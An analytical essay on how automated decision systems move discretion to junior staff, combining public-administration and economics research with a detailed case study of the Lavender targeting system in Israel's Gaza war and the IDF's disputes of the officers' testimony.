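# How Automated Decision Systems Shift Weighty Choices to Junior Staff

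## What discretion is and how automation moves it

According to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, an Israeli officer added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes during the war in Gaza. He reportedly did this on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

An automated decision system is software that sorts people, payments, applications or posts, and either acts on the result or passes it to someone who does. Tax offices, welfare agencies, armies and social media companies use these systems because they have more cases than their staff can read. People still choose which cases go in, type in the facts, set the threshold for action and approve the results. This work often falls to junior staff, and an organisation can easily treat it as clerical even when it determines who loses a benefit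 or whose house the air force bombs. Researchers in public administration have argued for decades about who really decides in large offices, and since about 2000 about how computers change who decides.

Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. A police officer who may warn or fine a speeding driver has discretion, but a clerk who must post a fixed fine for every speed-camera photograph does not. The operator is the person who runs an automated system day to day. Many systems give the operator a score, a number for how likely something is to be true of a person, item or case. For example, Lavender, an Israeli military system that Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed, gives people in Gaza scores for suspected affiliation with armed groups. The threshold is the score above which the system or its users act.

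Moving a threshold changes who is harmed. Suppose a benefits office scores 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. With the threshold at 0.8, the system flags 100 claims, 70 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 70%. The other 30 flags are false positives, which put honest claimants under suspicion. If an operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the system flags 500 claims, 150 of them correctly. The office catches 80 more fraudulent claims, but precision drops to 30% and false positives rise from 30 to 350. The software is the same in both cases, and technical skill can't settle whether the trade is worth making. If a caseworker reviews one of the 350 and pays the claim anyway, that is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's output.

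### From the counter to the system designer

Officials had this kind of discretion long before computers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucracies" for schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. These workers have to interpret general rules to apply them to particular cases. Lipsky saw a contradiction in the job: the public expects an individual response, but there are never enough workers, so they have to process cases in bulk. They cope by inventing shortcuts, and when a whole office uses the same shortcut in thousands of cases, it effectively becomes policy for the people affected.

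Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that Lipsky traced frontline workers' discretion to administrative dilemmas they had to get through somehow, not to their own values. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, which draws on a qualitative study, criticizes Lipsky for setting aside the discretion of senior managers, who can themselves produce the confused policies and thin resources that frontline staff then have to cope with. A junior employee's bad choice may therefore stem from a senior employee's decision about staffing.

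*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) uses two Dutch histories to show what happens to this discretion when the office buys computers. The first is the history of student grants. Officials in the old grants department knew many of their students and decided largely by judgement. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

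Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step forces an office to standardise the step before it. To print decisions, an office must use fixed categories, which require a fixed method of assessment, which in turn requires the same facts from everyone. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, though they were still formally responsible for the decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer produced the decision, and a person reviewed the substance only if the student objected. From about 1996 the agency began to phase out the clerks, since students could enter their own data.

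Traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances of a speeding case. Then the Netherlands moved such offences into administrative law and built a central collection agency around a computer system. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now brought a fixed fine. A prosecutor had been able to reduce a fine if the driver could show that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

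Bovens and Zouridis called the end state a system-level bureaucracy. In their account, system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts succeed the old officials and turn statutes into decision trees. Statutes contain vague terms, and someone has to define them before the program will run. For example, designers built one reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the student finance software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

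The two authors limited their argument to "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of similar cases under laws with an if/then structure and are run by a central organisation whose managers want efficiency. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

### Three predictions

The literature since then contains three rival predictions about where discretion goes.

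On one view, automation makes discretion disappear. If the law is detailed and a program applies it, the official's moods and prejudices stop mattering, and Bovens and Zouridis described this as the high point of rule-bound administration. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, agree that something disappears but regard it as a loss. By street-level algorithms they mean systems that make decisions directly about people and so fill the gap between a policy and the case at hand. A human official who meets a strange case can rethink the rule before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has, and its makers can correct it only afterwards, if anyone notices the mistake. Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed pictures of breastfeeding, and its moderators then had to work out whether a picture still counted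 if the baby was not actually feeding. Moderators could argue about that before they ruled, whereas an image classifier gives an answer at once, possibly a confident one. The rules still have gaps after the official is gone, but nobody can think about them before the decision is made.

Bovens and Zouridis predicted that discretion would move to designers. Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the prediction fit the Netherlands, if anything, better than before. Computers decided about 90% of 11 million annual tax returns, and 77% of child benefit applications in 2014. At the traffic fines agency, a small group of developers in a separate building had a good deal of freedom to propose changes to the software. Data analysts had become a second group with wide latitude, because they look for the patterns that mark a case as risky.

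The remaining prediction is that discretion moves to whoever controls the inputs and settings. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, take it from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state industrial monopoly. Its rules tried to cover everything but could not cover machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they decided how and when to do it, which gave them power that no organisation chart recorded. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that discretion in algorithmic systems also gathers wherever uncertainty remains. They cite Virginia Eubanks's research on Los Angeles, where one algorithm ranked homeless people by need and another matched them to housing. The ranking depended on a survey, and staff at different agencies recorded the same applicants differently,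 partly according to the applicants' attitude.

Each of these predictions implies a different pattern of results, so they can be checked. If discretion has disappeared, the same person should get the same result regardless of who is on shift or which version of the software is running. If designers hold it, results should change when the software changes but not when the staff do. If it lies in the inputs and settings, results should differ between offices that run identical software, as they did in Los Angeles.

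The evidence so far does not settle which view is right. Zouridis and his co-authors concede that in complicated areas of law, staff who enter data into the system can still influence its output. They also report a finding by two other Dutch researchers, Jorna and Wagenaar, that frontline discretion had not shifted at all but had become invisible to managers, because reports and work instructions had replaced the conversations in which they used to learn what their staff were doing. Luo (2024), in *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, a systematic review written as a master's thesis, concludes that new forms of discretion keep emerging and that the shift to system-level bureaucracy remains largely theoretical, with limited empirical support. That may understate the shift in handling tax returns, which looks real. But routine tax returns are about the most favourable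 case for system designers, and the more a decision depends on facts that someone has to interpret, the more reason there is to look at the person who enters them.

The third prediction needs a caveat, because people do not always gain power by doing work that the software cannot do. Pääkkönen and colleagues also discuss online piecework platforms, where automated checks accept or reject what workers submit. The workers put real effort and judgement into guessing what a check will accept, but they cannot overrule it.

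### Five controls an operator may hold

An operator's discretion usually comes down to one or more of five controls.

- Threshold: a fraud analyst lowers the score that triggers an investigation from 0.8 to 0.5.
- List of cases: an officer adds 1,200 names to a tracking system.
- Data entered: a housing worker in Los Angeles decides how to record a homeless applicant's answer.
- Override: a Dutch grants officer in the early 1980s rejects the award that the computer proposes.
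- Prompt or permission: an employee writes the instructions by which a language model sorts grants, or a developer lets an AI agent (a language model that takes actions with software tools) delete files without asking.

The controls differ in how many people one choice can affect and in what record it leaves. An override normally affects one person, and a careful office will ask for a reason. A new threshold or prompt can affect every later case, yet in many systems it is only a changed number or a few lines of text. Choices made during data entry are even harder to see, because an entry of "no fixed income" looks the same whether the clerk heard that answer or inferred it.

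Control of a setting can also pass to someone else without any reform. When an agency stores its threshold in program code, the developers control it. Moving the threshold to a settings page in the next version gives that control to the operator, and quite possibly nobody thinks of the move as a transfer of power.

### Formal and real authority

Being able to operate a control does not give someone the right to use it. Zouridis and colleagues stress that automation does not change the legal structure, and that a minister or top manager must still decide on a new application or a new link between databases. Whether that decision has any real effect depends on what the minister or manager knows.

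Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this point in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first, and both work to find out what each project would bring. The superior learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the subordinate does the same with probability e.

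If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because his favourite benefits her too on average, whereas a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore holds real authority when only he is informed, which has probability (1−E)e.

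For example, a subordinate may know his cases well (e = 0.9) while his superior's workload grows until she can properly review only one case in ten, down from eight in ten.

| Outcome | Light load (E = 0.8) | Heavy load (E = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Superior decides: E | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Subordinate decides: (1−E)e | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Neither is informed: (1−E)(1−e) | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Nobody has changed a rule or delegated anything, and the subordinate's share of the decisions has gone from 18% to 81%.

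How much the heavier load hurts the superior depends on how far she and her subordinate agree. Aghion and Tirole write B for her benefit from her favourite project and α for the fraction of B she can expect from his. Her payoff, before deducting for her own effort, is EB + (1−E)eαB. If B is 100, the heavier load lowers her payoff from 96.2 to 82.9 when α = 0.9, and from 83.6 to 26.2 when α = 0.2. An overloaded manager with like-minded staff can cope for a long time, which may be one reason organisations tolerate overload.

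Holding e at 0.9 is a simplification. In the full model, the subordinate tries harder when the superior is less likely to overrule him. If, for illustration, e always equals 1−E, his real authority starts at 0.04 and ends at the same 0.81, a larger swing than in the table. Aghion and Tirole regard the extra effort as a benefit. In their model, a firm does best with somewhat more subordinates than the superior can comfortably supervise, because overload makes the superior's promise not to interfere credible. They also show that urgency has a similar effect, since the superior checks a decision less thoroughly when there is less time before it loses its value.

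The result rests on strong assumptions. One superior and one subordinate (an extension adds more) carry out at most one project. Each learns either everything about the possible projects or nothing, and they cannot describe the projects in a contract beforehand. In the basic version, the subordinate earns a fixed wage and does not respond to money. His favourite project is never bad for the superior on average, and the payoffs leave out everyone else, including the claimant or the person on the list. The model is also about initiative, where the right answer is unknown at the start. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what misconduct looks like and closer checking improves behaviour. Changing a threshold without permission in an office that has a rule about thresholds is a monitoring problem, while choosing a threshold where no rule exists is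 closer to their model.

Automation also strains Aghion and Tirole's assumption that superior and subordinate do nothing when neither is informed. An automated system goes on producing flags, names or payments whether or not anybody understands them. In their model, only the superior rubber-stamps, or approves an output without examining it, but with an automated system the subordinate can do so too. The Dutch grants officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's award had formal responsibility and very little real authority, and the same was presumably true of the managers above them. In that situation, whoever last set the system up has control, which matches the earlier prediction about designers. The operator gains real authority where he knows more than his superior and has a control he can use.

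### Counting output, and taking the blame

How people use that authority depends partly on what their organisation measures. An activity metric is a target for output, such as strikes, recoveries, views or closed cases, that doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. Large automated agencies tend to use such metrics. Zouridis and colleagues observe that managers in system-level bureaucracies check only how much is produced and leave the content of decisions to the rules in the software.

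Two laws describe what tends to happen next. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to track. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart's law describes how the number loses its meaning once people respond to it in the way Campbell described.

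While nobody in the benefits office had a target, a flag was a fair sign of fraud, correct seven times in ten. Now the director asks for more flags, so the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5 and the monthly total rises from 100 to 500. On a chart of flags, this looks like a fivefold improvement, but the office has caught only about twice as many frauds, and most flags are now wrong. Nobody has falsified anything. The operator used a control he already had to do what the director asked.

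Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason why superiors may not notice bad decisions. They find that good performance measurement raises a subordinate's real authority, partly because a superior who can rely on incentives has less need to investigate. At General Electric in the 1980s, one of their examples, the corporate office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little other attention. That makes sense if the superior wants profit and measures it. An activity metric can also lead superiors to investigate less, but its figures can look good while the decisions get worse.

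When the decisions do come to light, people look for someone to hold responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to a complex automated system often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what the system did. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person shields the system from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open while a control room light led the operators to believe it had closed. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

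Elish's idea is a reason not to read too much into the name on an approval form, but it does not excuse every junior employee. An operator who had twenty seconds per case and no way to check the output is in the crumple zone. But an operator who chose a new threshold, roughly understood its effect and could have left the old one in place did make a decision, whatever his rank. His superior may still be answerable for the target that led him to change it, or for never saying who was allowed to do so.

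Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should follow real authority, so that directors and parent companies are more liable when they oversee fewer activities and people. This is fair to a superior who could not have known what her subordinates were doing, but it also means that she can reduce her liability by taking on more subordinates than she can supervise.

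## Gaza: officers who set thresholds and added names

Much of what the public knows about the 1,200 names comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed them for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that all six served in the Gaza war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets for assassination. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute central parts of what they said.

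The war began after 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. In earlier wars, the Israeli army had reserved the category of "human target" for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each target and find out where he lived and when he was there. The Guardian, which had early access to the six accounts, reported in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) that officers used to discuss each case before a legal adviser signed it off.

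After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, far more than officers could investigate by the old method. Junior staff did not make that decision, but it created the work that the software and its operators took over.

### From a score to a strike

Lavender draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searches the rest of the population for people with similar traits. +972 Magazine reports that it gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The exact inputs are not public, but in 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that built Lavender, published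 a guide to a similar "target machine" under a pen name. His examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. A companion system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike rather than people.

In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre said that his staff rank the results and "determine the threshold", and that people make the final decisions. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians, which one of them described as the system's peak.

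About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists wholesale, without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why a man had scored highly. For junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was male, since neither group has women in its military wing. B., whom Abraham describes as a senior officer, said that at this stage he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval".

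B. said that he and his colleagues had checked targets more carefully at first and stopped once the system seemed to be accurate. Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the check was so short, since a hundred targets at 20 seconds each would have taken only 33 minutes of his day. The remaining check only established whether the person on the line was male. It couldn't detect that a Hamas member had given his phone to his son or brother, which B. said happened often, and in those cases the air force bombed the wrong man's house.

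An officer copied the target's name into a tracking program to find him. One such program, "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his family home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. The officers said the army preferred to strike targets at home because surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, while catching a man during military activity took more work.

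Three officers said the army killed junior militants only with unguided bombs, because it wanted to save the expensive ones. The unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. This policy also spared some people, because attacking a junior militant in a high-rise would have required a more expensive bomb that can hit a single floor, and the army did not think he was worth it.

Finally, officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a set limit. One officer said the limit for a junior militant was 15, and another said 20. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home, and then rose again. The software that estimated how many people were in a house was inaccurate, and on several occasions the house was bombed after the target had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there.

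### A lower threshold on a slow day

B. said that on a day when too few people scored high enough to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us".

Lowering the threshold also changed what the army meant by a Hamas operative. B. said the definition was at times broad enough that the machine flagged civil defence personnel and police officers. He said these people helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers, and that it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on them. In the target room, whether a police officer was a legitimate target depended on a number that someone could change before the next morning's bombing, although this is a legal and moral question that a general or a government lawyer might debate for weeks.

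It is not clear who changed the threshold. B., a senior officer, says "we", so this is not a clear example of a junior employee changing a setting. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters in the first weeks, which would mean that the people who built the system had at least part of the control. Neither investigation reports who was allowed to lower the threshold, or whether anyone had to record the old value, the new value and the reason.

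The developers could also widen the list without changing the threshold. One of the six had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender. He said the team had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data, and that he did not consider them militants. A system trained on their data will give higher scores to civilians who use their phones in similar ways. An officer who kept the threshold the same would still have had more civilians on his list, and he could not have seen this from the settings.

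### What the 90% figure covers

Before the army relied on Lavender, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the people it had selected. They estimated its precision at 90%, and the army then approved the system for general use.

A sample of that size is respectable. If it contained 400 people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or about three percentage points either way. The true figure for the list that the staff sampled was therefore probably between 87% and 93%. With 200 people the margin would be about four points, and with 800 about two.

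But the result applies only to people above the threshold in force at the time. People just below it have lower scores, so if the scores are informative, a smaller share of them are militants. In a hypothetical example, the original list holds 10,000 people, and lowering the threshold adds another 10,000, of whom only half are militants.

| Group | People | Correct | Errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
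| Above the old threshold | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Whole list | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 70% |

The list has doubled, and the number of people on it by mistake has risen sixfold. Even the overall accuracy of 70% makes the decision look better than it was, because the officer who lowered the threshold was choosing whether to bomb the added 10,000 people, and half of them are on the list by mistake. If he still assumes 90% accuracy, he'll expect 1,000 mistakes among them when there are 5,000.

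A second check, using a fresh sample of 400 from the longer list, would have put precision at 70%, give or take 4.5 points, clearly below 90%. Intelligence staff had managed one such check within the first two weeks of the war, but the six officers do not mention another after the threshold changed.

There are also reasons to doubt that the 90% accuracy rate held when the list was at its peak. The Guardian notes that before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at roughly 25,000 to 30,000 people. If Lavender had found all 30,000 fighters, they would make up 81% of a list of 37,000. With 25,000 fighters, the maximum is 68%. These maximums are too low if the list also included Islamic Jihad members, and the estimates may have been wrong. Still, someone should have repeated the test once the list had more names than the estimated number of Hamas fighters.

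The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the sample as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the remaining 10% to be people outside the military wing. A clerk in a Hamas ministry is affiliated with Hamas in some sense. If the checkers counted people like him as correct, the share who fought was below 90% from the start.

Some of the officers defended the system anyway. B. said he had much more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there had lost people on 7 October, he said, and "the machine did it coldly". His argument is serious, because a grieving officer working from a file without a score might well have chosen more innocent men as targets than Lavender did, and his mistakes would have been harder to count. But Lavender only produced the ranking, and angry officers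 whose superiors were shouting at them decided how far down it to go.

Another officer thought it worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and he was willing to risk mistaken attacks and civilian deaths to save that time. He was open about this tradeoff, but his position depends on knowing roughly how many mistakes there will be, which the army no longer knew once the threshold had changed. A third officer called the junior militants "garbage targets" but considered strikes on them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence.

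### The 1,200 names

The tracking list began with several thousand people whom the army had specific reasons to pursue, including the members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and everyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One of the six officers told +972 Magazine that more names went into the tracking systems whenever the pace of assassinations slowed, and that officers of relatively low rank could choose them. He said he had added about 1,200 names himself in one day. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said, and "such decisions were not made at high levels."

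If the 1,200 names came from Lavender's list, as tracked names usually did, army policy had already made these people targets before the officer added them to the tracking program. But someone could be on that list for months without anything happening to him. Once his name was in the tracking program, the army could strike his house the next time he went home, with his family inside. If Lavender was right about 90% of the people it marked, about 120 of the 1,200 were not militants, and the number was higher if some of the names came from below the original threshold.

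The allowance of 15 civilians for each junior militant meant that adding 1,200 names theoretically permitted the killing of 18,000 civilians, or 6,000 when the allowance was down to five. Actual deaths from this batch must have been far below 18,000, because Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 people killed by all Israeli attacks in the first six weeks. Many of those on the list never came home or lived in buildings the army would not bomb, and many homes held fewer than 15 people. The allowance limited civilian deaths per strike but not in total, so an officer could add 1,200 names without asking a general for permission to risk 18,000 civilian lives, a request that would have started an argument.

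Adding the 1,200 people probably didn't feel like a decision at the time, because the task looked like data entry. Another of the six described it as copying and pasting from the lists that the target system produced, then waiting "to see who you can kill". The officer who added them did so because the number of attacks had fallen. He didn't describe learning anything new about any of them. The number of attacks was a measure of activity, and he could raise it by adding names.

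It is harder to say whether he overstepped his authority. He mentioned no rule reserving the choice for someone else, and another officer said that everyone Lavender had marked was in the tracking systems within a few weeks anyway. By that account, he did early what the army would have done regardless. But the timing could have mattered a great deal to the families. The same officer said that by the time the whole list went in, Israeli brigades had entered Gaza and fewer civilians remained in the north. If he added the 1,200 names before that, more relatives were at home when the alerts came. The investigation gives no date for the episode, so it is impossible to tell whether he did.

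### What the leadership handed down on purpose

New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials in Israel for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). They found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership issued an order, effective immediately, that gave mid-ranking officers much wider authority to strike. The order let these officers hit a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024).

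The order had no precedent in Israeli military history, according to a passage of the investigation quoted in Political Wire's *In each strike, the order said, officers had the authority to risk*. The order allowed the army to attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until they were alone outside, as it had before. For comparison, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

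The results showed up in the casualty records. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes the data the London-based monitoring group supplied for the New York Times investigation, including records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

The leadership delegated this authority openly. Its order named the rank of officer, the kind of target and the limit, and others could later find and quote it. An officer who risked 18 lives under the order was using authority his superiors had formally given him, and they can't plausibly blame him for exceeding it. The order came about two weeks before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use, so the policy of bombing low-ranking men in their homes was older than the automated process that made it possible on a large scale.

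Put side by side, the choices in the process had very different kinds of permission behind them.

| Choice | Who reportedly made it | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every Hamas fighter as a target | The army, as policy | Explicit |
| Risk up to 20 civilians per strike | Military leadership | Explicit order, 7 October 2023 |
| Adopt Lavender's lists without review | The army, after a sample check | Explicit, about two weeks into the war |
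| Check only that the target is male | Officers at first, then protocol | Commanders accepted it |
| Train on Internal Security Ministry staff | Data science team | Unknown |
| Lower the threshold when targets ran short | Target room or Unit 8200 | Unknown |
| Add 1,200 names to home tracking | One officer | General latitude, no specific approval |

The army treated the allowance as a decision because it was obviously about killing civilians. The threshold, the training data and the tracking list looked technical, and nothing in the testimony suggests that anyone senior saw them as choices about whom to kill. Yet each could change the number of dead as much as the allowance could. If the allowance per strike were halved but the number of strikes doubled, the total number of civilian deaths permitted would stay the same.

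A general might not have decided differently, because the pressure for more targets came from above. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an account from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

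By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it hit fewer than half as many in 51 days, or less than 150 a day. These figures cover every kind of target, so Lavender accounts for only some of them. Ben Daniel concludes that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to do what they intended. The essay is an opinion piece and reports the cabinet exchange second-hand, but the reported exchange fits what B. heard in the target room. In that exchange, Halevi said the army was short of approved targets, and officers could produce more of these by lowering the threshold or adding names to the tracking list.

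In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the operators and their superiors wanted much the same thing, at least in those weeks. A colonel who had to approve the 1,200 names would have faced the same fall in attacks and would probably have signed. Requiring his approval might still have helped a little. He would have had to put his own name to the list, and he would have seen the figure of 1,200 next to the civilian allowance. He might then have asked when anyone had last tested the list.

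Abraham now puts more emphasis on the people at the top than on the officers. He and the Israeli filmmaker Rachel Szor directed *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe the film as being about orders, policies and patterns of operation, not deviations from them. They interviewed 24 soldiers and concluded that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. That conclusion goes well beyond what the story of the 1,200 names can support, but the two are compatible, because an officer can act entirely on his own initiative and still do what the system around him was built to encourage.

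### The army's denial

The IDF told +972 Magazine that its AI systems were "auxiliary tools" that help officers incriminate targets. It said that an intelligence analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

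Much of the IDF's account can be true alongside the officers' testimony. The IDF may be describing rules that required an analyst to examine each target, while B. describes a practice in which that examination had shrunk to 20 seconds and one question. The claim that AI never chooses targets by itself is also consistent with B.'s account, because an officer approved every name. The two sides disagree about whether that officer had any real authority beyond his formal authority.

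The IDF told The Guardian that it has no AI that picks out terrorists or "tries to predict" who is one, but the officers described a score that does this for nearly everyone in Gaza. The lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre supports the officers. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had first used it in the May 2021 fighting. Either the IDF means something narrow by "predict", or one of the two accounts is wrong.

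The dispute resumed when *NAZA* premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. On 11 September, the IDF spokesperson rejected the film's allegations and objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) reports a military official's claim that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees worked in the first and had no access to the rest. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, according to i24NEWS, the army called the interviewees junior intelligence personnel.

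If the official is right, the witnesses can't say how often later stages rejected a name, which would seriously weaken the claim that approval was a formality. It would weaken the story of the 1,200 names much less, because the officer was describing what he himself put into the system, and his low rank is why the story matters.

The Guardian, which produced the film, disputes the official's claim. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports the newspaper's reply that some interviewees took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. Abraham and Szor describe one officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its ordinary life, and who then gave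 the clearance to bomb, which suggests that the officer worked near the end of the process.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents a more favourable case for the technology in an interview on how the IDF uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage. This may be true, but the same army could use one program to count the people in a building and another to find more buildings to strike. Total deaths could then rise even if each strike became more careful.

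### How far six witnesses can be trusted

The six accounts have weaknesses apart from the army's objections. The officers are all anonymous, all chose to talk, and all talked to the same journalist, who had strong views about the war. The Guardian's 2024 article rests on the same interviews, so it adds another newsroom's judgement but very little independent evidence on Lavender. The film's 24 interviews probably overlap with these six, because Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in earlier reports.

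The accounts also disagree on dates. E., one of the six, said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for only a week or two at the start, and gave it up mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and another officer said the tracking of the whole list came a few weeks after that. A., who worked in a target operation room, said the allowance of 20 civilians applied for most of his service. People in different rooms may have seen different things, or some may misremember. Either way, 37,000 can't be taken as the number of people the army bombed, and the process may not have run in the same way for months.

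The evidence for these claims is uneven. The wide authority to risk civilian lives is the best supported, because the New York Times reported it independently after more than 100 interviews. Several of the six officers described the sweeping adoption of Lavender's lists, and the claim about the lower threshold comes from B. The claim about the 1,200 names comes from one man, though he had little to gain by admitting to something he had come to regard as serious.

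### Is a fixed allowance lawful?

Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must judge this for each strike. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and definitely not on others, so an army can't set one tolerable number for a whole category of targets. An international law expert at the US State Department called a ratio of 15 civilians to one low-level fighter extreme.

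The limit of 20 may only determine who approves a strike, which would make the allowance legal. Below the limit a mid-ranking officer can decide, and above it he must go to a superior. He would still have to judge whether killing this particular militant is worth the expected deaths, and he should refuse a strike that would kill 12 people for little military gain. The New York Times's description of the order as a grant of authority fits this reading, as does A.'s remark that officers could act within the allowance "even without special permission". If this reading is right, the IDF can truthfully say that its procedures require an individual assessment.

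The officers said the allowance applied to all suspected junior militants regardless of importance, with no individual assessment, and A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". If so, an order about who may decide had become advance approval for any strike within the limit. This can easily happen in an office under pressure, because deciding whether a low-ranking fighter is worth 14 lives might take hours longer than checking that 14 is less than 20.

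Some critics consider the system itself illegal. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview by the German outlet netzpolitik.org with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. If that is correct, better supervision of the operators would not have been enough. But the outcome also depended heavily on how people used the scores. An army could have used the same ranking to decide whom to investigate first, with a full review before any attack. Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war.

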